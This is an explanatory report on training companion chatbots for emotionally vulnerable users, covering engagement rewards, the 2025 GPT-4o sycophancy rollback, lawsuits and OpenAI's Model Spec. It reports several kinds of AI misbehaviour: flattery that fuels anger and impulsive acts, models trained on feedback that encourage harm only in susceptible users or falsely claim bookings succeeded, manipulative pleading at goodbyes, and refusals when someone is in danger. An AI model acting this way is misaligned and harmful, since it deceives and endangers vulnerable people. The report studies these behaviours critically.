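# Behavioural targets for training AI companion chatbots used by emotionally vulnerable people

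## What are companion chatbots, who is vulnerable, and what does post-training change?

A companion chatbot is a computer program that people talk to regularly for company, personal conversation or emotional support. Most current ones use a large language model, which produces text by predicting, piece by piece, how a passage is likely to continue. Developers train this model further to give replies of a chosen kind. This *post-training* largely determines whether a lonely or suicidal person receives flattery, a refusal, a helpline number or a question about what happened. A *behavioural target* is a statement of how the model should respond in a given kind of situation.

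### Dedicated companions and general assistants

Some companies sell chatbots as companions. Replika, which the American company Luka released in 2017, gives each user one lasting character that plays a friend or, for paying subscribers, a partner, spouse, sibling or mentor. On Character.AI, which two former Google engineers founded in 2021, and Chai, a similar app, users write and share their own characters. The same model may therefore play a detective for one person and a therapist for another.

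OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are general assistants, meant mainly for work, study and everyday questions, but people also use them for company. People use companion products for practical tasks too. In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) sorted conversations donated by Character.AI users into two groups by topic, and one of the groups was help with computer code. The term "companion chatbot" therefore has to depend on how people use a product, whatever its developer intended.

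The usage figures measure different things, so they can't be added together. Character.AI had more than 20 million monthly active users in October 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times (*Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets*, 2026). Replika passed 40 million users in 2025, but that looks like a running total of sign-ups rather than a count of current users. The best figure for Claude is a share of conversations, from Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025). An automated analysis of about 4.5 million conversations found that 2.9% were "affective", meaning personal exchanges in which an adult user wanted advice, coaching, counselling, companionship or romantic roleplay. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations.

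That share is small, but it probably understates how many people are involved, because someone who asks Claude for forty pieces of code and then once for comfort adds very little to a share of conversations. Anthropic also found that long coaching or counselling conversations occasionally turned into companionship, which the person had not come for. A developer therefore cannot sort users by purpose at the start of a conversation.

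The most widely cited figures on teenagers' use come from a 2025 survey by Robb and Mann, cited by Chu and colleagues, which found that 72% of American teenagers had tried an AI companion and 52% used one regularly. The survey came before Character.AI barred under-18s from its chatbots in November 2025, so it may no longer reflect which services teenagers use. It is consistent with the company's records a year later. The Greek newspaper Ta Nea reported in *Character.AI* (2026) that the company still held more than 21 million American accounts, of which over 2.1 million, or roughly one in ten, belonged to minors. These figures count stored accounts, not current conversations.

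### Vulnerability as a trait and as a state

An emotionally vulnerable user is someone whose distress, isolation, mental illness, age or dependence makes a bad reply more likely to harm them. Some vulnerability is lasting, as with a fifteen-year-old or someone with long-term depression, but much of it comes and goes, sometimes within a single conversation.

Chu and colleagues measured stable and passing vulnerability separately. For the stable part, they combined questionnaire scores for depression, anxiety and loneliness into a measure of psychological risk. For the passing part, they labelled each user message as distress with an outside cause, internal distress, a request for help with a personal struggle, the expression of a significant belief about oneself or the world, or none of these. The two measures can easily differ, since a person with a high depression score may spend an hour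 on a spreadsheet, and a person with unremarkable scores may read, halfway through planning a holiday, that their partner is leaving.

Belief is the least obvious item on that list, because a user who has just become convinced of a hidden mission may show no distress and may be in excellent spirits. The danger is that the chatbot keeps agreeing with them. This is a serious form of *sycophancy*, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of what is true or good for them.

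A user's temporary state matters more directly for training than a lasting trait, because the model usually has the user's messages but not their medical history. A rule such as "be careful with depressed users" gives it little to act on. A target has to describe what a worrying message, or series of messages, looks like.

### How many people this concerns

The best-known estimates come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, published on 27 October 2025. OpenAI put ChatGPT's weekly users at about 800 million that month, so the estimates can be roughly converted into numbers of people.

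| What OpenAI looked for | Share of weekly users | Head count at 800 million |
|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

OpenAI notes that the groups overlap, since one person can show signs of more than one kind of risk. The total is therefore between 1.2 million people a week, if the overlap were complete, and just under 3 million, if there were none. Being included in the count is not a diagnosis, and because such conversations are rare, even a good detector will wrongly flag many users.

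Many people enjoy talking to a chatbot and come to no harm. OpenAI tried to count something closer to *emotional reliance*, which is attachment to the chatbot that comes at the expense of the user's relationships, wellbeing or obligations.

OpenAI's figures cover one month and its own product, and the company warned that they might change materially as its methods improved. They also describe a general assistant, so there is no reason to expect the same proportions on Replika or Character.AI, where people come looking for company.

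### What post-training changes

Suppose a user writes: "My sister has stopped answering my messages. You're the only one who listens." A model trained only to predict text was trained on novels, forums, advice columns and quarrels, and could continue in the style of any of them. Post-training narrows this range, usually in the following order.

1. **Example replies.** People write good replies to messages like this one, or pick them out from a larger set. The developer then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that replies of this kind become more probable. This is *supervised fine-tuning*.
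2. **Comparisons.** The model produces two replies to the same message. One promises to always be there and adds that the sister clearly doesn't deserve the user. The other acknowledges that the silence hurts and asks how their last conversation went. A rater marks the better one. Judging is quicker than writing, and a comparison also carries information about what to avoid. Training on such judgements is *preference training*.
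3. **A reward model.** Nobody can rate every reply the chatbot will ever give, so the developer trains a second model to predict the raters' choices. It gives each reply a score, r. In the standard version, the predicted chance that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of two points means about 88%.
4. **Reinforcement learning.** The chatbot writes many replies, the reward model scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights so that high-scoring replies become more likely. Developers commonly subtract a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, because otherwise the chatbot tends to find strange text that scores well and reads badly.

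Some developers train directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, and some have another language model judge responses against written criteria. Whatever the method, the company ends up with one set of weights that has to serve both the grieving user and the one who wants a recipe.

OpenAI has partly disclosed who supplies the judgements. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners helped with its October 2025 update. Some wrote ideal replies to mental-health messages, and others rated replies from different models. These replies and ratings could serve as training examples and comparisons, but the company does not say how much of this material it used for training and how much for testing.

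### What lies outside the weights

A chatbot's behaviour depends on the product around the model as well as the model's trained weights. Before the conversation starts, the developer usually gives the model a *system prompt*, standing instructions that the user does not normally see. On a site like Character.AI, the character description serves a similar purpose, and an ordinary user may have written it. *Classifiers*, smaller models that sort text into categories, may scan messages for signs of self-harm and trigger a warning, a helpline number or a human review. The product may also *reroute* the conversation to a different model partway through. OpenAI reports doing this with sensitive conversations, as well as widening access to crisis hotlines and reminding users to take breaks.

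Changing these layers is quicker than retraining, so companies under pressure tend to do it first. The layers also make it hard to tell what post-training has achieved. OpenAI estimates that replies falling short of its standard on suicide and self-harm became 65% less frequent, but it introduced both the improved model and additional safeguards during that period. The new model may account for most of the drop, but its effect can't be separated from that of the safeguards using this figure alone.

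### Target, reward and behaviour

The written target, the reward and the behaviour are three separate things that are often confused. The target is a written statement of what the model should do, such as support the user's relationships with other people. The reward is the number that training increases, and it may be a poor proxy for the target. If raters prefer replies that promise to always be there, training rewards those promises, whatever the document says. A company may also reward time spent in the app, which isn't a measure of the target at all. The behaviour is how the model responds to real people, in conversations longer and odder than those in training. A model can score well throughout training and still fail to meet the target in real use.

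OpenAI's own figures suggest how far a model's behaviour can fall short of its developer's goals. The company said the relevant additions to its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave, made longstanding goals more explicit. Yet on a set of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about emotional reliance, the previous version of GPT-5 behaved as desired only 50% of the time, according to OpenAI's automated grading. After the update, that score rose to 97%. Scores also rose from 27% to 92% for psychosis, mania and similar conditions, and from 77% to 91% for suicide and self-harm.

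OpenAI chose the conversations because models were likely to fail on them, so the results do not mean that the old version mishandled three in four such conversations in ordinary use. The grading also follows detailed guides that the company was refining as part of the same work, and the old model may never have trained on such exact criteria. Still, OpenAI's own measurements show that the old model's behaviour in hard cases did not reliably meet a goal the company called longstanding.

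Outsiders can only infer what a chatbot was trained for from its behaviour. Chu and colleagues analysed about 47,000 conversational turns using inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for the reward that would best explain what a system does. They say this cannot recover what the company actually trained for, and they call the result an "effective reward". In their data, GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, leaned towards advice when users were distressed, Replika asked questions and offered warmth, and Character.AI showed no dominant habit, perhaps because its users' characters differ so much. The comparison between platforms needs some caution because users donated the Replika and Character.AI conversations, while the GPT-4.1 ones came from a four-week study that the researchers ran.

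Perhaps more telling, GPT-4.1 gradually asked distressed users fewer follow-up questions over those four weeks. When the distress was internal, it also increasingly set boundaries or made a *referral*, a recommendation to contact a person or service outside the conversation. It seems unlikely that anyone would have chosen this change as a target.

### What the lawsuits allege, and where they stand

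In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco over the death by suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, encouraged his suicidal thinking, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They also allege that OpenAI had instructed the model to assume the user had good intentions, and that this behavioural target overrode a safeguard that would have sent Adam to crisis resources.

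OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Its court answer blames misuse and cites the company's terms of service, according to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*. The company also argues that Adam had been suicidal for years before he used the chatbot, and that ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources or trusted people more than 100 times. The two accounts of the chatbot's behaviour conflict less than they seem to, because a model can make a hundred referrals and still make matters worse in the rest of the conversation. The chat logs cited in OpenAI's answer are under seal.

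At the end of January 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered 13 lawsuits, including Raine, to be coordinated, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) puts the number at 12. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT endorsed suicidal thoughts and reinforced delusions. In August 2026, the court was still deciding which lawyers would lead for the plaintiffs, as MLex reported in *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

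More suits followed on 14 October 2026, when eight state attorneys general separately sued OpenAI, chiefly over its claims that the product was safe. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states also cite sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company was trying to manipulate users and make them dependent. Transcripts alone are unlikely to prove this allegation about what OpenAI was training for.

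Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. He had felt that he was in love with a Character.AI character. According to the Los Angeles Times, the suit alleged that the company neither alerted his mother nor offered help when he expressed suicidal thoughts. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle this suit and several other families' suits on undisclosed terms, so no court will rule in those cases on what the chatbots did or caused. Kentucky sued Character.AI the same month, and Pennsylvania sued in May over characters that allegedly posed as licensed medical professionals.

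Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, when it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, as CNA reported in *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. Private lawsuits and official investigations were still open in December. The company's announcement of 2 December, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), names a new firm called Smirks and Pangs as the winning bidder for the platform and gives 7 and 8 December as the dates of the court hearing. The sale includes the AI models but not the accounts of under-18s. If the court approves it, the new owner will decide how the models should answer a distressed user.

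## What happens when a companion is trained for engagement or approval?

*Engagement* is how much and how often people use a chatbot, and *approval* is how highly they rate its replies. Every conversation with a companion chatbot leaves a record of how long the user stayed and whether they came back, and many services also collect a thumbs-up or star rating. Developers can turn these records into a reward at almost no cost, while clinicians' judgements are slow and expensive to gather. Engagement and approval probably rise when a chatbot helps people, but they can also rise when it doesn't, and training on them rewards the chatbot either way.

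### Chai's reward model

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) is an unusually open account of training for engagement, published by Chai Research, the company behind the Chai app. It describes the whole pipeline and reports tests on live users. The models are now outdated, but Chai's method of obtaining labels would work with any model.

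The chatbot was a version of GPT-J 6B, an openly available language model with six billion weights, fine-tuned on novels and other literature. Ordinary dialogue data had led to bland replies. Chai's researchers then trained a much smaller model, GPT-2, as the reward model. Given the end of a conversation, including a possible next reply, it estimated the probability that this reply was engaging. For each user message, the chatbot produced four candidate replies and the user saw only the one with the highest score, a method called *best-of-N* selection (here, N = 4).

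Best-of-N doesn't change the chatbot's weights, but it can still change much of what users see. Suppose one candidate in ten ends on a question that is hard to leave unanswered, and the reward model always scores such replies highest. The user would then get one of these replies 34% of the time with four candidates (1 − 0.9⁴) and 81% of the time with sixteen. Chai found that going from four candidates to sixteen lengthened conversations by about another 14%, but it stayed at four because of the cost and delay.

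The reward model needed millions of labelled replies, and Chai took the labels from the conversations themselves. A reply counted as engaging if at least K user messages followed it. (The formula as printed puts one reply in both classes, but the definition of K in the text settles the matter.)

With K = 2, the value that worked best in Chai's tests, a reply counts as good if at least two user messages follow it. In a conversation of six turns, each a user message followed by a reply, replies 1 to 4 therefore count as good and replies 5 and 6 as bad. The user in such a conversation might be lying awake after a quarrel with her sister. Reply 2 claims that the sister has never cared about her, and she keeps writing in order to argue. Reply 5 calms her down. Reply 6 suggests that she get some sleep and ring her sister in the morning, which she does. The rule labels reply 2 good and reply 6 bad,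 and it would also have labelled reply 6 bad if that reply had bored her into closing the app.

Most conversations end for reasons unrelated to the last reply, such as the user's bus arriving, and over millions of examples these accidents average out. But advice to go to bed or call a friend will still tend to come shortly before the end of a conversation. A reward model should pick up that pattern more precisely as it trains on more data, and so score reply 6 lower.

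### What the live tests measured

Chai ran A/B tests, giving a new version to randomly chosen users while the rest kept the old one. Tests of conversation length usually lasted twelve hours. To measure *retention*, the share of users who come back after a given number of days, Chai followed groups of at least 10,000 new users for thirty days. According to the abstract, conversations were up to 70% longer and retention rose by more than 30%. Both figures are relative, so if ten users in a hundred returned on day 30 with the old version, about thirteen would with the new one.

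The abstract presents the second gain as a result of the first, but the detailed results are less clear-cut. Chai compared three reward models over the same thirty days, including one trained on whether users pressed the button to request a different reply.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
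| The user does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The model that lengthened conversations the most did the least for retention. Extending a conversation and getting users to return later seem to be partly different goals, and a company that says it optimises "engagement" could mean either.

The length measure also excludes the longest conversations. Irvine and colleagues counted only conversations of up to 100 messages, because a few on the app were so long that the average would not stabilise. That was statistically reasonable, but on one day in October 2022, more than 6,000 conversations (1.2% of about 531,000) ran past 500 messages. If emotional reliance was developing anywhere on the app, these would have been an obvious place to look for it.

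The tests measured conversation length, retention, requests for another reply and star ratings, but not wellbeing. The paper treats being engaging and entertaining as the whole purpose of a social chatbot. A reward model trained to predict four-star ratings, the highest possible, lengthened conversations by only about 1%, well within the margin of error, so the replies users rated highest were not especially the ones that kept them writing.

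### What companion companies say they optimise now

Chai's public position has changed little. *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), a follow-up paper, calls user engagement "the main objective function". On its *Applied Research* page, the company, which now writes its name in capitals, names monetisation and engagement as the metrics that better models raise. A talk listed on its *AI Post Training* page covers preference-trained models "optimizing for user retention", and the timeline in its *Strategic Round II* credits the best-of-four reward model, deployed in March 2023, with a huge boost to day-30 retention. In a June 2025 press release, CHAI boasted that its users spent almost three times as long in the app as ChatGPT's users did (196% more).

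These pages are written for investors, recruits and the press, and they show what the company wants others to judge it by. The company may also do safety training that it advertises less. In July 2026, while Apple was reviewing the app, CHAI (2026) reported that its founder believed the latest version was the safest it had released.

Character.AI's chief executive put it more carefully when announcing the company's bankruptcy, naming "a safe and engaging user experience" as a top priority, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper on improving a chat system already in public use, is more specific, and its primary indicators of success for every test of a new model are how many users are active and how much they use the product.

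A company can choose between finished models by engagement without using engagement as a training reward. If a team builds twenty versions over a year and keeps whichever holds users longest, it is doing best-of-N selection on whole models, which in practice may have much the same effect as training for engagement. Some developers have promised not to optimise for time spent, but they could still train on approval without breaking that promise.

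### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI trained an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on approval. It began releasing the update on 24 April 2025 and had to withdraw it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), besides flattering users, the update validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

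OpenAI trains its models on several weighted reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how that can happen even if the primary signal is unchanged. A user wants to send a furious message to his boss. Reply A encourages him, and reply B asks what he hopes the message will achieve. A scores 4 and B scores 6 on the primary signal, while A scores 9 and B scores 5 on the thumbs signal. If the thumbs signal carries 20% of the weight, B scores higher overall, 5.8 to 5.0. At 40%, A scores higher, 6.0 to 5.6. OpenAI has not published its real weights, and it called its explanation an early assessment.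 The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and nobody outside the company can say how much each change contributed.

OpenAI's automated tests gave good results before the release, but none of the tests it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Users in the A/B test liked the new model, but this test was unlikely to reveal the problem because it measured approval, which OpenAI had just trained the model to get more of. The only warning came from a few expert testers, who felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI weighed their concerns against the good test results and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

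By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night, which took effect quickly, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour or personality problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, to try some models first with volunteers, and to announce even small updates. Whether later models are less sycophantic has to be measured separately.

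### Training on simulated users

Five months before that update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested an extreme version of the same idea in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already been through safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies from 1 to 10. After each round, the researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as a thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as a thumbs-down, trained the model on both, and repeated the process.

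Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. When simulated users in a therapy-like setting wanted encouragement for drug use, theft or violence, the model learned to give it. In a booking setting where the tool always failed, it learned to claim that the booking had gone through.

Not everyone would reward such replies, so the researchers ran the therapy setting again with only 2% of users doing so and the other 98% rewarding sensible advice. Each conversation came with a short profile of the user, and the profiles of the 2% suggested someone gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in these users and gave the rest ordinary good advice. The result held when the profiles did not describe the users as gullible.

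Training can reward a chatbot for encouraging susceptible users even if they make up only 2% of its users. Let *a* be the extra reward from encouraging a susceptible user, and *b* the reward lost by encouraging anyone else. If the chatbot has to treat everyone alike, it gains only if 0.02*a* is greater than 0.98*b*, so *a* would have to be more than 49 times *b*. If it can tell the two groups apart, it can encourage only the susceptible users, gaining 0.02*a* and losing nothing. The other users' responses therefore protect susceptible users only while the model can't distinguish between them, and a companion that remembers months of conversation has plenty of information for doing so.

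Adding standard safety data, up to three quarters of the training material, did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, although it improved the model's scores on public safety tests. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking setting the trained model stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to talk users out of making them, which is harder to detect. Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly missed the trained behaviour, and when 2% of users were susceptible, scores were about the same as before training.

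It is unclear how far these findings apply to real products. Williams and colleagues did not study real users, and they concede that parts of their set-up were unrealistic. Conversations in the therapy setting lasted for a single reply. Training over as many as ten steps became unstable and did not make the behaviour noticeably worse. However, the same pattern appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Williams and colleagues also cite a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues, which found that training on human evaluators' judgements can produce models that mislead those evaluators about factual and coding questions.

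The GPT-4o episode is the closest thing to a public test of this finding, and it confirms only part of it. Real thumbs-up data seems to have pushed a large commercial model towards agreement, and OpenAI saw cases in which the memory feature made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. But the company described a general shift, not different treatment of susceptible users. It gave no breakdown by type of user, and without one, selective behaviour like that in the simulation would be very hard to detect.

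### What companion apps reply when users say goodbye

A goodbye is a useful moment to study because the user has just told the chatbot they want to leave. For the Harvard Business School working paper *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) collected 200 replies to goodbyes from each of six apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four messages with the companion before sending a scripted goodbye, although the abstract calls these real farewells. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply was manipulative, for example by making the user feel guilty, hinting at something they would miss, or describing the character grabbing their arm.

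Such replies followed 59% of goodbyes on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai, an average of 37.4% across the five apps. The sixth app, Flourish, which is built around mental wellness and sold no premium extras at the time, produced none.

Chai, the company with the most openly documented engagement reward, had the lowest rate of the five, which complicates any simple account of engagement training. Training for longer conversations evidently need not make a chatbot plead when users try to leave, and pleading can have other origins, such as romantic fiction in the model's training text or a character description written by a user. The study does not establish the cause, as De Freitas and colleagues acknowledge. Still, a company that selects models by how long users spend with them has little reason to remove pleading if it keeps users talking.

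Manipulative replies to a goodbye do keep people chatting, at least for a minute or so. In an experiment, 1,161 adults each chatted with a companion for fifteen minutes, said goodbye and received either a neutral or a manipulative reply. They were then free to leave. After a neutral reply, people stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages. After "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.60. De Freitas and colleagues put the largest effect at 14 times the neutral level, a ratio that looks so large because the neutral level was close to zero. All five manipulative replies tested increased the time people stayed and the number of messages and words they sent.

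Statistical analysis suggested that people stayed out of curiosity and anger, and enjoyment explained none of the effect. In a second experiment, hinting at one more thing made people stay longer without changing their enjoyment ratings, whether they had chatted beforehand for five minutes or fifteen. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which the participant had written back after a manipulative reply. About three quarters of these people repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite about it. Under the simplest version of Chai's labelling rule (K = 1), one polite second goodbye would be enough to label the manipulative reply as engaging. With K = 2, the user would have to write back twice.

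A further experiment suggests that measuring approval would not reveal the problem either. Needy and coercive replies made people more inclined to quit the app and to warn others about it. Replies that hinted at one more thing, which had kept people longest, had neither effect. A company tracking ratings and cancellations would probably remove the needy and coercive replies but keep the hints.

The participants were paid adults talking to a character they had just met, so the study doesn't show how months of such replies affect someone who is attached to the chatbot. There is little evidence on that so far. IBTimes UK's *AI Breakups Are Leaving People Totally Shattered* describes a University of Washington preprint on 16 young adults in romantic relationships with AI companions. In one case, the companion produced a threat of suicide after the user suggested ending the relationship.

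### Could longer use be a sign of benefit?

Spending hours with a companion is not in itself evidence of manipulation, since people also spend hours with good friends. A lonely user who returns every evening may do so because it helps. De Freitas says in Harvard Gazette's *Chatbot attachment issues* (2026) that attachment to an AI is "not problematic per se" and can bring a sense of security that makes people more resilient. His group's earlier research found that companions can reduce loneliness, and he told Karpas in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (2026) that chatbots could in theory provide the benefits without the harms.

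This seems right, but it means that a rise in engagement is evidence of neither harm nor benefit. The farewell experiments separate the two only at the moment when people try to leave. People who have said they want to go, enjoy the exchange no more than others and then say goodbye again are not staying for their own good. The experiments can't show whether the conversation before the first goodbye was worth having.

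A randomised experiment would settle whether engagement reflects benefit. It would assign users to a chatbot trained for engagement or to one trained on some other target, then measure their loneliness, sleep, time with other people, and whether they are glad of the hours they spent on it. If engagement reflects benefit, the group that uses the chatbot more should also be doing better some weeks later. If the extra hours come with no improvement, or with regret, the training has done little except increase use.

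Chai already had most of this design in 2023, with groups of 10,000 people and thirty days of records, but it lacked a questionnaire. It would also have needed to send the questionnaire to people who stopped using the app. Otherwise the comparison would cover only those who stayed, and a chatbot would score well if everyone it made miserable had left.

Measuring the average effect would not be enough either. If everyone answered, a trial with two groups of 10,000 could reliably detect a difference in loneliness scores as small as about 0.04 standard deviations. But if 2% of users are susceptible in the way that Williams and colleagues simulated, each group would include only 200 of them, and a difference among those users would have to be about seven times larger to be reliably detected. The researchers would need to identify vulnerable users before the trial starts and recruit many more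 of them than a random sample would include.

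## What do developers and laws say the chatbot should do?

A developer that doesn't want engagement or approval to determine how its chatbot behaves has to write down a different standard. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a long document for this purpose. Companies that sell companion chatbots disclose much less about how their models should reply. Since late 2025, laws in New York, California and China have also set minimum requirements.

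These texts differ a good deal in length and purpose, so the table compares them on the same five cases.

| The user | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution | California and New York companion laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| discloses suicidal thoughts | Listen, offer crisis resources, stay in the conversation | Always give basic safety information when life is at risk | Refer the user to a crisis service |
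| voices a delusional belief | Acknowledge the feeling without affirming the belief | General rules on honesty and flattery | Nothing specific |
| is in love with the chatbot | Be warm, but don't undermine human relationships | Give support, and care that the user has other support | Notices that the chatbot is not human |
| wants to end the chat | General ban on manipulation | General ban on manipulation | Nothing specific |
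| is under 18 | Separate, stricter rules for ages 13 to 17 | Age-appropriate replies; Claude's own app is for adults | California only: break reminders and limits on sexual content |

### How OpenAI ranks its rules

OpenAI (2025) set out its main rules for distressed users in the Model Spec of 27 October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the updates of December 2025 and August 2026 dealt mainly with teenagers, but the August update also clarified how the model should handle false or unsupported premises.

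Every instruction in the Spec has a level of authority. Root rules rank highest, and nobody can override them in a conversation. They are followed by OpenAI's system-level rules, instructions from developers (here, companies that build products on OpenAI's models), instructions from users, and finally guidelines, which context alone can override. The section on real-world relationships and the bans on encouraging self-harm, delusions or mania are root rules. The advice on how to talk about mental health is at the user level, so a developer or user can explicitly change it. A company that builds a companion on an OpenAI model may therefore choose a brisker tone, but it can't instruct the companion to tell users to drop their friends.

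When two root rules conflict, the model should default to inaction. That makes sense for a request about explosives, but it is less helpful when someone is in danger, because a refusal may be the worst available reply.

### Suicidal thoughts and false beliefs

If a user expresses suicidal thoughts, the model should convey that they are not alone and that people and services can help, and advise them to get immediate help if the danger is imminent. The same applies when the signs are indirect. Someone who writes that everyone might be better off without them hasn't stated any intention, but the context can still point to a credible risk. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user who has lost their job and can't pay the rent asks where to buy rope. The approved reply expresses concern and suggests a helpline, without saying where to buy rope. Some people who only wanted rope will get that reply too,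 which OpenAI has evidently accepted.

The user-level advice is more detailed. The model should acknowledge feelings and help the person explore them, without giving a diagnosis or pretending to know what they are going through. It should never change the subject or quit the conversation. OpenAI illustrates this with a user who says they might kill themselves, and it rejects three possible replies. One changes the subject, and another tells the user to think of all the good things in life. The third says that the chatbot is no therapist, recommends finding one and gives a helpline number. So a bare *referral* fails OpenAI's own standard, even though the number is correct. (What the chatbot should do once the user has declined the referral is a harder problem, which a later section takes up.)

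For delusions, OpenAI says the model should affirm the user's emotional experience without affirming or escalating an ungrounded belief that might lead to distress. The right reply depends on the user's state. In OpenAI's first example, a user calmly reports that newscasters can read their thoughts. In the approved reply, the model says that minds sometimes find meaningful patterns in coincidences, and asks whether the newscasters have ever failed to mention what the user was thinking. In the second example, the user adds that this is becoming stressful and asks why the newscasters are targeting them. The model should now decline to supply reasons. It should also suggest talking to a clinician or someone the user trusts, and give emergency contacts. OpenAI marks the gentle questioning from the first example as having "minor issues" in the second, because it doesn't respond to the user's distress.

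This is a reasonable distinction, but a user with a dangerous belief may show no distress. OpenAI partly addresses this with an example about mania, in which a user who hasn't slept for two nights wants to fly to Iceland the next day to "connect the final dots". In the approved reply, the chatbot encourages the user to rest and talk to a professional or a loved one, and it doesn't look up the flights. A cheerful, well-rested user with a false belief would still be closer to the first newscaster example, where the approved reply opens by granting that the user seems to have noticed "a strong link". A convinced person could easily take that as agreement.

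### Attachment, goodbyes and time on site

OpenAI doesn't forbid adults to treat ChatGPT as a companion, but it does forbid any relationship that undermines the user's capacity or desire for human relationships. In OpenAI's example of a user confessing romantic feelings, the approved reply calls closeness natural and says the feelings are fine if they don't harm real-life relationships or cause the user to withdraw. The rejected reply returns the feelings and promises to see the user "like they never could". ChatGPT may tell a lonely user "I'm here if you'd like to talk", but not that it wishes it could hold them.

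The model also may not *proactively* escalate emotional closeness. That wording leaves unclear what should happen when an adult asks for affection night after night and the chatbot only follows. Each reply could comply with the rule against initiating closeness, so a developer would have to apply the broader rule about human relationships to the whole history. A later section covers whether such attachment is harmful, and for whom.

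A user's goodbye falls under general rules. The model must not pursue an agenda of its own, and OpenAI lists psychological manipulation among the forbidden means of steering people. Using guilt to keep a user from leaving would clearly break this rule, but it is less clear whether a teaser would. On 16 March 2026, OpenAI announced an update to its GPT-5.3 Instant model to reduce "teaser-style phrasing" such as "You'll never believe…". These teasers resemble the hint of one more thing that kept people in the chat longest in De Freitas and colleagues' farewell experiments. OpenAI doesn't explain where the phrasing came from, but a general ban on manipulation had not kept it out of the product.

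A specific rule on goodbyes would be easy to write for most conversations. The model would say goodbye and add nothing that invites another message. The rule would need an exception for a user who has spent an hour describing despair and then suddenly says goodbye. That farewell may be an indirect sign of suicidal intent, so the model would have good reason to ask one more question.

OpenAI has also made a commitment about its own training. Its root rule "No other objectives" bars the model from pursuing revenue or upselling for the company. The rule's October 2025 wording doesn't mention time spent in the app, but OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the section as a commitment to optimise replies for user benefit rather than revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site".

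Hours of use alone don't show which use is "non-beneficial", so OpenAI needs a separate measure of benefit to apply its promise. Unless it publishes that measure, outsiders can't check whether it keeps the promise. It is also unclear whether the promise covers choosing between finished models by how much people use them.

The Spec describes how OpenAI intends its models to behave, and the company aims to keep it at most about three months ahead of what they actually do. In its own tests covering the whole Spec, OpenAI reports compliance of 72% for GPT-4o, 82% for GPT-5 Instant and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

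### What changes when the user is a minor

OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced principles for users aged 13 to 17, built on four commitments:

- put teenagers' safety first, even when it conflicts with other goals;
- promote real-world support, including offline relationships;
- treat teenagers as teenagers, without talking down to them or treating them as adults;
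- be transparent about what to expect.

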